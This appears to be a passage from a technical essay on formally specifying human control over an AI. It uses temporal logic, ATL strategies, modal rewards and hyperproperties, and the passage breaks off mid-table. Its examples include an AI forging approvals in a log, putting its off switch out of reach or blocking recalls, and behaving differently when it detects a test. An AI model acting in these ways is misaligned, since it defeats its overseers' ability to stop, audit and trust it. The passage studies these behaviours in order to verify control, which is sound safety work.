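Neither of them has to list every state. A checker can build the product as it searches and stop at the first violation. A symbolic checker stores a set of states as a formula instead of a list. For example, the formula for "the human approved twenty steps ago" covers half of the 1,048,576 patterns but mentions only one of the twenty variables. The bibliography of *A Comprehensive History of μCRL and mCRL2* (2026) includes a 1992 paper by Burch, Clarke and colleagues, *Symbolic Model Checking: 10²⁰ States and Beyond*, and 10²⁰ is about 28 million times the number of ten-step histories above. The same bibliography lists a 2009 paper by Clarke, *My 27-year Quest to Overcome the State Explosion Problem*, so the difficulty persisted.

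Guessing can also make the product smaller. The bound of 2ᵏ applies only if the past alone determines the memory. An automaton that guesses can look for violations of the twenty-step rule with 22 states. It waits, picks a step at which the human does not approve, counts twenty steps, and reports a violation if the AI then takes a major action. It may also start partway through the count, to cover the first twenty steps. If there is a violation, some guess will find it, so the engineer can still prove the invariant that no guess ever leads to a report. The added variable is no longer a history variable, but it doesn't remove any trace from the model, because the automaton can always go on waiting.

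This trick is of limited use in the guaranteed-safe AI framework, where a specification may involve a probability. Suppose the human never approves, and at each of ten steps the AI tosses a fair coin to decide whether to take a major action. The probability of a violation is 1,023/1,024. But the automaton can guess only one step, and must guess before the coin lands, so it reports a violation with probability at most 1/2. As Esparza and colleagues note, checking probabilistic systems usually requires an automaton with at least some determinism. That can bring back the larger sizes, but for both versions of the requirement.

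The size of the encoding matters more to the people who write and review requirements. The condition "approved exactly twenty steps ago" is five words long, but it takes twenty update rules to write as a chain of variables and would take more than a million rows as a table of modes.

### The requirement comes before the monitor

The invariant for R1, "mode ≠ violated", means nothing without the table that defines the modes. Suppose one cell is wrong and the monitor stays *unlocked* when the AI takes a major action and gets no new approval. A single approval would then permit any number of major actions. The invariant would look the same, and the proof that an AI satisfies it could still be valid. To notice the mistake, a reviewer has to know the trace requirement that a major action uses up its approval.

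The trace requirement defines what counts as a correct monitor, so an engineer who keeps only the state version loses the standard for judging it. Premise 4 leaves out this loss, but the engineer can easily avoid it by keeping both versions, treating the trace requirement as the definition, and proving that the monitor matches it.

The table sorts sequences of signals and actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones, so it defines a trace property in another notation. This is true even if, as a supporter of state definitions could consistently argue, the table is itself the definition and doesn't encode a separate sentence. The only disagreement is then about which notation people can review more reliably.

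Formulas are not always better in that comparison. The English phrase "always paid before getting on the bus" doesn't specify whether one fare covers two rides. The formula does, but only readers who know how S works can tell what the answer is, whereas the table for R1 shows it in a single cell. Experts also make mistakes in formulas. When Tourneur and Duret-Lutz (2017) implemented two families of formulas from Kupferman and Rosenberg's paper in the Spot software library, they had to correct both, although some of the errors were obvious typos.

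It is usually easier to turn a requirement into a monitor than to recover the requirement from the monitor. *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) gives a method for turning a deterministic automaton into an LTL formula, where LTL can express it, but the formula may be triply exponential in length. Shorter formulas may exist in particular cases, but a reviewer who has only a large monitor cannot count on recovering a readable requirement from it.

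This affects how people could check the work of an AI that writes specifications. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) ranks ways of producing a safety specification from 0 to 7, according to how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. At level 5, an AI composes the specification entirely from parts that humans have audited. An auditor can judge "each major action uses up an approval given at an earlier step" by asking whether that is what people want. If the AI supplies only modes and transitions, the auditor first has to work out what they mean.

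### A history variable is not a log

The objection starts from the point that a state can contain a record of the past. That record could be a history variable or a log. A history variable exists only in the proof, and its value is correct by stipulation. Lamport and Merz point out that nobody has to build it, since only the system's original variables need to exist in hardware or software. A log is a real file that a program writes to disk, and it can be incomplete or wrong.

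The log can differ from the actual trace in several ways. If the log misses an approval, a monitor that reads it will flag a major action that was in fact approved. It is more dangerous for the log to miss a major action or include an approval that nobody gave, because the monitor may then accept a trace that breaks R1. The worst case is that the AI may be able to write to the log. An AI that adds an approval before each of its major actions always satisfies the condition "the log shows an approval for every major action", but it still violates R1, which depends on what the human actually did.

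If we treat the log as a stand-in for the approvals, a general warning about proxies from Dalrymple and his co-authors applies. They write that a proxy may track the real thing well in normal situations but stop tracking it once it becomes a target for optimization.

The engineer therefore needs two sets of variables in the world model, one for the events and one for the log entries, and assumptions about how they are related. For R1, it is enough to assume that every approval in the log corresponds to a separate approval that the human gave no later than the entry, and that every major action appears in the log immediately. Then, if the log never contains more major actions than earlier approvals, the same is true of the events. The log can miss some approvals, which makes the monitor too strict but never too lenient.

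These assumptions can fail, and the failure rate limits the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proved safe in the model over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the only possible error is a false log entry, with a probability of one in ten thousand per step. The guaranteed probability of safety is then about 90 percent over a thousand steps and about 37 percent over ten thousand.

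Anyone who wants to check R1 while the AI is running must observe approvals and major actions, so trace-based definitions need a log too. The framework lets a specification refer to variables that nobody observes, so a proof made in advance can use the true history. But Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the relevant aspects of the world model be open to audit or to monitoring at run time. Meeting that request for R1 requires modeling who can write to the log, how approvals get into it, and how someone would discover a false entry.

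## Requirements about what the human could still do

R3 requires that at every moment the human can still bring the AI to idle, whatever the AI does. Even a complete and accurate log may not show whether this requirement is met, because the human may never have tried to stop the AI, or the AI may have obeyed when it could have refused.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a distinction from philosophy between categorical facts, which are about what is true, and modal facts, which are about what could or could not be true. That the Eiffel Tower is brown is a categorical fact, and that it could have been another color is a modal fact. R1 and R2 depend on categorical facts about what the human and the AI do, whereas R3 depends on a modal fact.

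### A possible path and a strategy

"The human can still bring the AI to idle" might mean only that some possible continuation leads to idle, or it might mean that the human has a strategy, a rule for choosing each next move, that leads to idle whatever the AI does. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) describes a railroad crossing where the first kind of claim is true and the second is false. A train asks a controller for permission to enter, and the controller can grant the request, deny it or delay. Some path takes the train through the gate, because the controller may grant the request, but the train has no strategy for getting through, since the controller can deny every request.

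The LTL formulas of the earlier sections cannot express either meaning. A system satisfies an LTL formula if all its traces do, so LTL has no way to require that some trace exists. Branching-time logics such as CTL (computation tree logic) can do this. In CTL, A means "on every path from here" and E means "on some path from here", so the weaker version of R3 is

AG EF idle.

For the stronger version, Alur and colleagues introduced alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL. It replaces E with an operator that names who has the strategy:

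AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F idle.

The double brackets can also contain a group, such as an operator and a technician. The formula then means that the group has a collective strategy to enforce the condition, as *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) explains.

Alur and colleagues call the weaker kind "collaborative possibility" and the stronger kind "adversarial possibility". In their example, a computer's processors share memory, and none should ever lose access to it for good. Engineers had written this requirement in CTL, but their formula guaranteed only that the processors could cooperate to give each one access. The ATL version guarantees each processor access whatever the others do.

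The weaker version of R3 is nearly useless as a definition of control. The AI could always idle at the next step, so this version holds even in the simplest eighteen-state model, where no signal constrains what the AI does. From here on, R3 means the stronger version.

### Computing what the human can force

A model with four positions is enough to see how the computation works. The AI is either supervised, delegated (working on its own), out of reach of the off switch, or idle. The human and the AI choose their moves at the same time, and the human can see the current position. (What people can force when they see less is a separate problem.)

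| Position | Human's moves | AI's moves |
|---|---|---|
| supervised | continue; delegate; stop, which leads to idle | none that matter |
| delegated | recall, which always leads to supervised; wait | if the human waits: carry on, or put the switch out of reach |
| out of reach | none that matter | stay; return to delegated; idle |
| idle | leave idle; restart, which leads to supervised | none that matter |

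We find the positions from which the human can force idling by working backward from idle. In each round, we add every position where the human has a move that leads to one of the positions already found, whatever the AI does.

- Start: the set contains only *idle*.
- Round 1: *supervised* joins, because stop leads to idle. *Delegated* does not join yet, since neither of the human's moves there leads directly to idle. *Out of reach* does not join, because the AI can stay where it is.
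- Round 2: *delegated* joins, because recall leads to supervised.
- Round 3: *out of reach* still does not qualify, so the set stops growing.

The human can therefore force idling from the supervised, delegated and idle positions. The round in which the computation adds a position is the number of steps the human needs from there, so the human can force idling within two steps from any of the three.

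If we instead add every position from which at least one choice by the human or the AI leads into the set, we add *out of reach* in the first round, because the AI could choose to idle. The set then contains all four positions, so the CTL formula is true everywhere.

For an AI in this model, R3 is equivalent to the invariant

position ≠ out of reach.

An AI satisfies the invariant if it never puts the switch out of reach, but not if it may do so while the human waits. The invariant needs no history variable because the rules of the model depend only on the current position. If the human can force idling from the delegated position, they can do so however the AI got there. In this respect, R3 is easier to turn into a state condition than R1, which needed a monitor.

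The method works for any finite model. Alur and colleagues show that checking an ATL formula takes time proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula, and that symbolic checkers for CTL need few modifications to handle ATL. They also caution that the number of states is typically exponential in the length of the system's description, so model size remains a problem, as it usually is in model checking.

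A yes-or-no answer can leave out how close the human comes to succeeding. Suppose there are two stop buttons, and each time the human presses one, the AI can disconnect one at the same moment. No fixed plan guarantees a stop, because the AI may disconnect the button the human presses every time. But a human who chooses by tossing a coin succeeds with probability at least 1/2 on each try, whatever the AI does, and ten tries all fail with probability at most 1/1,024. Alur and colleagues describe a one-step game of this form, in which one player cannot force a result and the other cannot prevent it. Under the guaranteed-safe framework, such a design could score close to 1, whereas the ATL formula is false.

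The result also depends on what the modeler assumes about the AI. A modeler can add fairness constraints to ATL to exclude traces where a player forever ignores an available kind of move. If we assume that an AI out of reach of the switch will not stay there forever, the human can wait for it to return to the *delegated* state and then recall it, so *out of reach* joins the set. But this is a liveness assumption, so no finite observation could refute it, and it relies on the AI to give back the control it has taken.

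### Same state, same history, opposite answer

If one rule changes so that the AI can block a recall, a blocked recall leaves the position *delegated*. Round 1 still adds *supervised*, but round 2 no longer adds *delegated*, because the AI can block every recall. The set of positions from which the human can force idling shrinks to *supervised* and *idle*.

Suppose an AI has been supervised for three steps and delegated for one. The human can force it to idle in the original model but not in the new one. The present state and the full history, including every signal and action, are the same in both models, so no condition on the state and history gives the right answer in both.

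The system's future behavior doesn't determine whether R3 holds either. An AI that never blocks a recall and never moves the switch produces exactly the same set of traces in both models, but it satisfies R3 only in the original one. In the new model it fails R3 as soon as the human delegates, because it could then block a recall, even though it never will. So R3 is not a trace property, and premise 1 is false for it. R3 is not even a condition on the system's whole set of traces. The guaranteed-safe framework can still express R3, because its specifications take both the world model and the policy as inputs.

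Alur and colleagues give a similar example with two yes/no variables, x and y. One process controls x, and its environment may set y to either value at every step. In one version the environment chooses y without knowing the next value of x, and in the other it can make y depend on that value. Both versions have the same traces, but the environment can keep x and y equal forever only in the second.

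R3 can fail an AI for a move that its policy never makes. An engineer who has proved that the policy never blocks a recall could instead count only the moves the policy makes, but this requirement is weaker than R3 because the human's power then depends on the policy. If somebody retrains the AI, or a fault makes it act differently, that power may disappear. Under the weaker requirement, the AI has no free choices. If the rest of the world is also deterministic, the human alone decides which path to take, so "some path" and "a strategy" mean the same thing and the AI passes in both models.

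### Skalse and Abate's theorem

Skalse and Abate prove a related result about reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns to maximize a reward. An ordinary reward function gives a number R(s, a) for taking action a in state s. The AI maximizes the expected sum of these numbers, with later rewards counting for less. A *modal* reward function has a third input, the transition function τ, which specifies how likely each next state is after each action:

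R◇(s, a, τ).

The main example is the instruction to "always be able to return to the start state". It requires the AI to keep a way back open, even if the AI never uses it. A modal reward could give the AI 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering a state from which it cannot return to the start. The penalty depends on the transition function τ, which determines which states have a way back.

Two rewards count as equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate call an ordinary reward *contingently equivalent* to a modal one if the rankings agree for one particular τ, and *robustly equivalent* if they agree for every τ. A modal reward is *vacuous* if a single ordinary reward gives the right ranking for every τ, which means that its dependence on τ makes no real difference. Their Theorem 3 has two parts:

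- For every modal reward and every τ, there is an ordinary reward that is contingently equivalent.
- Unless the modal reward is vacuous, no ordinary reward is robustly equivalent.

Fixing τ and defining R(s, a) as R◇(s, a, τ) proves the first part. The second part follows directly from the definition of "vacuous", so the theorem does not establish which modal rewards are non-vacuous. That has to be shown case by case.

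A two-room example shows that an ordinary reward cannot express the instruction about returning to the start. The AI starts in the first room. Policy A stays there, and policy B walks into the second room and stays there. In one world the door between the rooms opens from both sides, while in the other it locks behind the AI. Suppose the modal reward is −1 for every step spent in a room with no way back to the start, and 0 otherwise. A and B tie in the first world, and A is better in the second. But B never tries the door again, so each policy has the same trace in both worlds. An ordinary reward therefore gives each policy the same total in both worlds, so it cannot make them tie in one and rank A higher in the other. Letting the reward depend on the whole history would not help, since the histories are identical too.

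Theorem 3 is about rewards, so it does not apply directly to R3. R3 divides states into those where the human can still force idling and those where the human cannot, without ranking policies or adding up numbers. The theorem's transition function also describes a single agent acting in an environment. Skalse and Abate note that one natural instruction, never to enter a state where the AI could not receive a feedback signal, makes sense only with several agents. The same is true of R3, whose model must specify what follows from each combination of a human move and an AI move.

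In any given model, we can compute the states from which the human can force idling and use that list as a state condition equivalent to R3. This is a fixed-model equivalence, like the one between R2 and a deadline. An *every-model equivalence* would require one list to agree with R3 in all models with the same states. The blocked recall shows that no single list can do this, because the correct list includes *delegated* in one model but not in the other.

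For R3, whether the objection succeeds depends on which of these two standards is used. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare seventeen ways of specifying an objective. They count one formalism as at least as expressive as another if, in each environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. This standard lets an engineer rewrite the objective for each environment. Under it, the first part of Theorem 3 implies that modal rewards add nothing to ordinary ones, although they add a great deal under the every-model standard. Skalse is an author of both papers, and their results are compatible because they use different standards.

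### Can a world model settle the matter?

Skalse and Abate consider fixed-model equivalence inadequate for reinforcement learning. For the instruction about returning to the start, somebody would have to list by hand every state from which the start can be reached. This is laborious and requires detailed knowledge of the environment, but a major purpose of reinforcement learning is to work in unknown environments. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017) likewise argues that it is hard to specify tasks reliably with reward functions. In one of its examples, the aim is to maximize the chance of never entering a bad state, and no reward function makes the desired behavior optimal. A reward can reflect the expected number of visits to bad states, which is a different quantity.

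Supporters of state definitions can reasonably reply that a computer can produce the list of states from a world model, which the guaranteed-safe framework normally includes because the verifier needs one. *ATL*AS* (2025) presents a tool that verifies strategic abilities automatically. Backward computation can work even for models with infinitely many states. *Localized Attractor Computations for Infinite-State Games (Full Version)* (2024) uses simplified games that overestimate the set of states from which a chosen player can win.

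Skalse and Abate outline a way to avoid the manual work without using a model. While learning its main task, the AI would also learn to estimate how well it could do from each state at a side task, such as returning to the start. The reward could then depend on that estimate. They did not implement the method, but they expect it to perform well.

The reply succeeds for a model that never changes, and the engineer can then replace R3 with an invariant computed by a program. But world models change. Suppose the engineer has proved "position ≠ out of reach", and a tester then discovers that the AI can block recalls. After the engineer adds this move to the model, the old invariant may still be true and have a valid proof, but it no longer means that the human can stop the AI. To compute the new list, the program needs both the definition of R3 and the new model, so the engineer must keep the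 definition.

The engineer could instead add a variable to the state for whether the AI can block recalls. A single model then covers both cases, and the list includes *delegated* only when the variable is "no". This works for every possibility the engineer has thought of. However, the variable describes what the AI can do, which no record of the past contains.

Dalrymple and colleagues also describe an approach with no world model. It is level 5, the highest on their scale of world models, and requires the specification to hold in every possible world. A list of states that a program computed from one model does not help at that level.

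### When the model allows more than the world does

World models are rarely exact. Dalrymple and colleagues want them, if feasible, to err on the side of caution by allowing everything that could happen and perhaps more. An invariant that holds on all the traces of such a model also holds on the real ones, but a "some path" claim may be true only because the model includes a path that does not exist in reality. Suppose nobody knows whether an AI that has put the switch out of reach would ever idle by itself. A cautious model allows for it, so EF idle is true at *out of reach* even if the real AI never idles there.

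A claim that the human has a strategy still holds when the model includes extra behavior, provided two conditions are met. First, the modeler must treat the extra behavior as adversarial, meaning that it may happen but the human cannot count on it. A strategy that works against every response in the model then also works in the world, where the possible responses are a subset of those in the model. Second, the human's moves in the model must also be available in the world. For example, if the model includes a radio recall that works from any distance, the computation adds *out of reach* to the set in round 2, but that result is wrong if the real radio's range is too short.

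The modeler therefore has to specify which choices belong to the human. The world-model function W(s, a) has no separate input for the human's move. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modeling human behavior as a set of possibilities and having the verifier check the specification for each one. This suits a requirement that must hold whatever people do. But for R3, if the verifier treated all choices as adversarial, including the human's, it would have to allow for a human who never presses stop, and the computed set would contain only *idle*. If it treated every choice as cooperative, the set would contain all four positions. R3 requires a model that separates the human's moves from everything else, for example with a function W(s, a, u), where u is the human's move.

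A cautious test can reject a strategy that fails only against behavior the real AI is incapable of. *Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* (Belardinelli, Ferrando and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a third answer, "undefined", to true and false. Its models contain *must* moves, which are certainly available, and *may* moves, which might be. A claim that a strategy exists is true only if some strategy made of must moves succeeds on every course of events that may occur. It is false only if every strategy made of may moves definitely fails. Otherwise, it is undefined.

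If we don't know whether the AI can block a recall, this method gives "true" for supervised and idle, "false" for out of reach, and "undefined" for delegated. The engineer then knows to investigate whether a recall can fail. Belardinelli and colleagues prove that every "true" or "false" answer also holds in the original, exact model. They use the method to shrink models by merging similar states, and in a scheduling example this let them verify cases that were too large for existing tools.

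Strategy claims are also more likely to stay true when an engineer combines several models. Alur and colleagues point out that if a component has a strategy that guarantees some result whatever its surroundings do, it still has one when the engineer adds the rest of the system. A claim that some path leads to the result may become false, because the other components may never take the steps that path requires.

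An engineer who replaces one model with another can also check whether the human's abilities carry over. *Alternating Refinement Relations* defines a suitable comparison, called alternating simulation. For each move the human has in the old model, the human must have a move in the new model whose possible results all match possible results of the old move. A computer can check this in polynomial time. Comparing the two sets of traces is not enough, since the human can have different abilities in models with the same traces.

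## Requirements that compare one trace with another

R3 is not a trace property because it depends on moves that may occur in none of the system's traces. R4 requires the AI to act on the human's signals and not on whether it is under test, and R5 requires those signals to make some difference to what the AI does. Both can be checked from the system's complete set of traces, but only by comparing traces with one another. A history variable records only the trace it belongs to, so it probably cannot help.

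### Conditions on a whole set of traces

Clarkson and Schneider coined the word *hyperproperty* for a condition on a whole set of traces. Formally, a system T is a set of traces, and a hyperproperty H is a set of such systems. T satisfies H if T ∈ H, whereas it satisfies a trace property P if T ⊆ P.

A main example of such a requirement is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982. It requires that commands from users with a high security clearance make no difference to what users with a low clearance see. Suppose that on one trace a general opens a file and a clerk then sees the message "disk busy". This trace alone doesn't show whether the system leaks information, because that depends on whether the system has another trace on which the general does nothing and the clerk still sees the same message.

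Averages are another example. Suppose the mean response time over all executions must be at most one second, and a system has ten traces with one request each. Nine of the responses take 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 seconds, and the tenth takes 3 seconds. The mean is 0.75 seconds, so the system complies, but a system with only the slow trace would not. If the rule instead limits the mean within each execution, it is a trace property, and the slow trace violates it in both systems.

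*On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (2025) points out that requirements about what somebody knows also compare one trace with another. An operator who can see only a status lamp knows that the AI is idle if it is idle on every trace where the lamp has looked the same so far. If the lamp shows green on every trace, the operator learns nothing from it, even on a trace where the AI is idle.

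Trace properties are a special case of hyperproperties. For every trace property P, the set of all subsets of P is a hyperproperty that accepts exactly the same systems. So if two systems have a trace property, the system that contains the traces of both has it too, and a system with a trace property keeps it when some of its traces are removed. R4 can fail when two systems that satisfy it are combined, and R5 can fail when traces are removed from a system that satisfies it.

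### R4 and R5 as formulas

*Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) introduced HyperLTL, which is LTL with names for traces. ∀π means "for every trace π of the system" and ∃π means "for some trace π of the system". The name shows which trace a fact is about, so action(π) is the AI's action on π. The operators G and F move along all the named traces together, so a formula compares step 7 of one trace with step 7 of another. CTL also has "every path" and "some path", but a CTL formula can refer to only one path at a time.

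For R4, Finkbeiner supplies almost the right formula. It states *independence*, meaning that certain outputs depend only on certain inputs. On any two traces, the outputs must agree up to and including the first step at which the inputs differ. With actions as outputs and signals as inputs, this is one step too strict. In Finkbeiner's setting a machine chooses its output before it sees the input of the same step, but in the eighteen-state model the AI responds to a signal within the step. An AI that takes a minor action on approval and idles otherwise would fail as soon as the signals differed. Without that last step, the formula is

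∀π ∀π′. (action(π) = action(π′)) W (signal(π) ≠ signal(π′)).

"A W B" means that A holds until B happens, or forever if B never happens. The formula therefore requires the AI to act the same on any two traces until the human's signals differ, or forever if they never do. It has no term for the circumstance, so two traces with the same signals must have the same actions even if one is a test and the other is real use.

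Observational determinism, as Finkbeiner writes it, compares inputs only at the first step. Used as a version of R4, it would count obedience as a violation. If the human gives the same signal on two traces at step 1 but signals stop on only one of them at step 5, an AI that idles in response acts differently on two traces with the same first input, which the requirement forbids.

R5 needs one quantifier of each kind:

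∀π ∃π′. G(circumstance(π) = circumstance(π′)) ∧ F(signal(π) ≠ signal(π′)) ∧ F(action(π) ≠ action(π′)).

Under this formula, every trace must have a partner trace with the same circumstance at every step, on which the human signals differently at some step and the AI acts differently at some step. Finkbeiner's formula for noninference, a variant of noninterference, also begins with ∀π ∃π′, but its partner trace has no secret inputs and looks the same from outside.

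The formula for R5 does not require the different signal to come before the different action. An AI that tosses a coin at step 1 and ignores the human satisfies R5, because the partner trace can have the other coin result at step 1 and a different signal at step 9. R4 excludes this AI. In a system that meets both requirements, the actions on two traces cannot differ until the signals have differed, so the different action must be a response to the human.

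An AI can meet all of these requirements while listening to the human only at step 1 and then either idling forever or taking minor actions forever. Ruling it out requires a partner trace that branches off at each step, so that the human's later signals matter too. HyperLTL cannot express this directly because all its quantifiers come at the beginning of the formula. Clarkson and colleagues also define HyperCTL*, a richer logic that allows new quantifiers in the middle of a formula.

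Because R4 and R5 use different quantifiers, they are refuted in different ways. Two traces with the same signals and different actions are enough to refute R4. *Hyper Separation Logic (extended version)* (Gospodinov, 2026) treats the existence of such a pair, with the same inputs and different outputs, as a hyperproperty in its own right, called nondeterminism. Refuting R5 requires showing that some trace has no partner anywhere in the system.

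### No memory of a single trace captures R4

Suppose some trace property P captured R4, so that a system met R4 exactly when all its traces were in P. Consider two systems:

- The *test system* contains every trace that stays in test and on which the AI takes a minor action at every step, whatever the human signals.
- The *field system* contains every trace that stays in real use and on which the AI idles at every step, whatever the human signals.

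Each system meets R4 because the AI acts the same on all its traces, so all the traces of both systems are in P. If we combine the two systems into one, its traces are all in P, so it should meet R4 as well. But when the human never signals anything, the AI in the combined system takes minor actions in tests and idles in real use. These traces have the same signals but different actions at step 1, which violates R4, so no such P can exist.

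The combined system describes a single AI that checks at the start whether it is under test, so it is not an odd case. The proof also works for the more worrying AI that idles in tests and becomes active in real use.

The proof also covers added memory. Suppose an engineer adds a variable m to the state and writes a condition on the enlarged states, and the values m may take along a trace depend only on that trace. Then we can check each trace separately to see whether the condition holds at every step for all permitted values of m. A system satisfies the condition exactly when every one of its traces passes this check, so the condition is a trace property of the original system. Since no trace property captures R4, this condition cannot capture it either.

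This applies to the full history, the R1 monitor and the pending flag. It also applies to prophecy variables, because their guesses are about the rest of the same trace. Lamport and Merz's rule for adding a history or prophecy variable considers one behavior at a time, regardless of which other behaviors the system has. For each behavior of the original specification, the enlarged one must have a behavior that differs only in the values of the new variable. Acceptance conditions such as "the flag is off infinitely often" don't help either, because they also apply to a single enlarged trace.

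For R3, an engineer working with a single world model can use a computed list of states instead of the definition. No such list can replace the definition of R4 if it has to work for every AI in the model. For any trace in the simplest eighteen-state model, an AI can play back that trace's actions while ignoring both the human and the circumstance. This AI meets R4, and the chosen trace is one of its traces. If every AI that meets R4 satisfies a trace property, that property must therefore contain every trace. Every AI that fails R4 then satisfies it too, including one that behaves well only in tests.

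A state condition can still guarantee R4 if it specifies the AI's response to each signal. For example, "the AI idles if the human signals stop and takes a minor action otherwise" allows six of the eighteen states. Any AI that satisfies this condition meets R4, because the signal alone determines the action. But the condition also rejects some AIs that meet R4, such as one that also idles when the human is silent. R4 allows any response to a signal, as long as the AI gives the same one in tests and in real use. For an AI that does many kinds of work, nobody could write down the right response to every signal in advance.

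### Removing traces can break R5

Suppose an AI takes minor actions until the human first signals stop, and then idles forever. The human may give any signal at any step, and either circumstance may come next. This system meets R5 because any trace with a stop signal has a partner on which the human never signals stop and the AI keeps taking minor actions. Any trace without a stop signal has a partner on which the human signals stop at step 1.

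Suppose we remove every trace that contains a stop signal. On the remaining traces, the human may approve or stay silent, but the AI takes minor actions either way. R5 fails because no trace has a partner on which the AI acts differently. Every remaining trace was already in the larger system, so a trace property that held for the larger system would also hold for the smaller one. R5 is therefore not a trace property.

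The AI is the same in both systems. It would still idle after a stop signal, but in the smaller system the human never sends one. R5 therefore depends on what the human can signal as well as on how the AI responds.

Removing traces from a system cannot break R4, because it leaves fewer pairs to compare, but combining systems can. The reverse is true of R5. Combining systems cannot break it, because every trace keeps its partner, but removing traces can.

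| | Combining systems that comply | Removing traces from a system that complies |
|---|---|---|
| Any trace property | still holds | still holds |
| R4 | may fail | still holds |
| R5 | still holds | may fail |

An engineer can apply these two tests to any proposed definition of control. The definition is a trace property exactly when it passes both, provided that the combination test covers any number of systems, even infinitely many. Suppose a definition passes both, and let P be the set of all traces of compliant systems. The system with exactly these traces complies because it combines compliant systems, and so does any system with only some of these traces. The compliant systems are therefore exactly those whose traces are all in P.

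Premise 1 of the objection, that every trace-based definition of control is a trace property, is false for R4 and R5. Premise 2 applies only to trace properties, so it does not cover R4 and R5.

### What refinement preserves

Designers often begin with a description that leaves many choices open, then settle them one by one. Each decision removes traces, so every version is a refinement of the one before. If the first version has a trace property, all later versions have it too, so designers don't need to prove it again.

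Hyperproperties may not survive this process. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that holds a secret bit and outputs 0, 1 or the bit itself, with nothing to determine which. The rule is that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. The original system obeys it, but a refinement that always outputs the bit does not:

| Secret bit | Possible outputs of the original | Possible outputs of the refinement |
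|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

Everything the refinement does, the original could also have done. With the original, an observer learned nothing from an output of 0 only because either secret could have produced it. In the refinement, only one secret can produce a 0, so an observer who sees a 0 learns the secret.

Security researchers know this problem as the *refinement paradox*. Kammüller (2024), in *Shadowing the Isabelle Insider and Infrastructure Framework*, works out conditions under which a refinement is secure, with a flight radar system as the example. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) describes a similar failure between two communicating parties. The sender can never infer the receiver's full status in the abstract design, but a refinement of that design leaks information to the sender.

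R4 avoids the paradox because it is a safety hyperproperty, and Clarkson and Schneider prove that a system that satisfies a safety hyperproperty still satisfies it after traces are removed. They define safety hyperproperties by analogy with safety properties. Whenever a system violates one, a finite set of finite trace beginnings shows the violation, and neither continuing those traces nor adding others can remedy it. For R4, two beginnings are enough, one from each of two traces with the same signals and different actions. Other rules can need more. For example, if a system splits a secret into k shares and may output one share per run, it takes k runs to show that all the shares can get out.

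R4 achieves this by being strict about chance, so it rejects even an AI that tosses a coin to choose between idling and a minor action. Security researchers met the same difficulty with programs whose output varies at random. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2022) gives an example program that reads a secret number h and a public number l. If h is greater than l, the program outputs l plus an arbitrary natural number. Otherwise it outputs the larger of l and an arbitrary natural number. In both cases the output can be any whole number from l upward, so an observer learns nothing about h.

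Such programs satisfy generalized noninterference, which requires that for any two traces there is a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public inputs and outputs of the other. A looser R4 could similarly require that for any two traces there is a third with the circumstances of one and the signals and actions of the other. The AI that tosses a coin meets this requirement, since the coin could have produced the same actions in the other circumstance.

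But a system that meets the looser version may no longer meet it after refinement. If a programmer replaces the coin with a rule to idle in tests and take minor actions in real use, every remaining trace could have come from the coin, but the AI now acts on the circumstance. Clarkson and colleagues discuss a program like the one with the secret bit. Their program might be acceptable if its choices make every output equally likely, but an adversary who can influence those choices could use it to leak the secret. An engineer who adopts the looser R4 therefore also has to show that the AI's choice is random and will stay random.

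Another option is to restrict what counts as a refinement. *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation* (2021) discusses a stricter notion, due to Attiya and Enea, that preserves all hyperproperties. Forward simulation, a standard proof method, matches the steps of the new system with steps of the old one. By itself it does not preserve *hyperliveness*, the class of hyperproperties that can still be satisfied after any finite set of observations. R5 is in this class because the missing partners could always be among the traces not yet observed. The paper adds a progress condition to forward simulation so that it also preserves hyperliveness.

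### Proofs in a world model that allows too much

The same problem can arise when nobody changes the AI. A cautious world model of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues want contains every trace that can really occur and perhaps others, so the real system is a refinement of the modeled one. If R1, R2 or R4 is proved in the model, it also holds for the real system, but R5 may not hold there even if it is proved in the model.

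Suppose the model allows a stop signal at any step, and the AI idles forever after the first one. An engineer correctly proves R5 in this model. But in the plant, nobody has connected the stop button's cable, so no stop signal ever reaches the AI. The plant's traces are the model's traces minus every trace with a stop signal, and R5 is false of them. Extra traces in the model only make a proof of a trace property more conservative, but here they are the partners that R5 requires.

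The engineer could add a second, smaller model that contains only traces that are certainly possible, even if it omits some real ones. If every trace in the larger model has a partner in the smaller one, R5 holds in reality, because every real trace is in the larger model and its partner is real. The two models play the same roles as the may and must moves in the test for strategies. But R5 requires partners to have the same circumstances at every step. If the larger model includes a sequence of circumstances that cannot occur, the traces with that sequence have no partner in the smaller model and the proof fails. The engineer can therefore be cautious about other things but has to model the circumstances exactly.

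Checking R5 also requires the engineer to put all the possible human behaviors into one system. For a trace property, a verifier can check each behavior separately, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, and get the same result as checking them all together. For R5, separate checks can give a different result. If one of the behaviors is a fixed sequence of signals, the system for that behavior contains no trace on which the human signals otherwise, so R5 fails however obedient the AI is.

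### Why control depends on what did not happen

A supporter of state definitions may reply that nobody should define control by comparing traces. On this view, an operator controls a machine if it does what the operator says. Any claim about what the machine would have done after a different order is speculation about events that never happened, which no inspector could find in a record.

Comparing two AIs shows what this view leaves out. One idles from the human's first stop signal on, while the other idles from step 5 on, whatever the human signals.

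| Human's signals | Listening AI | Clockwork AI |
|---|---|---|
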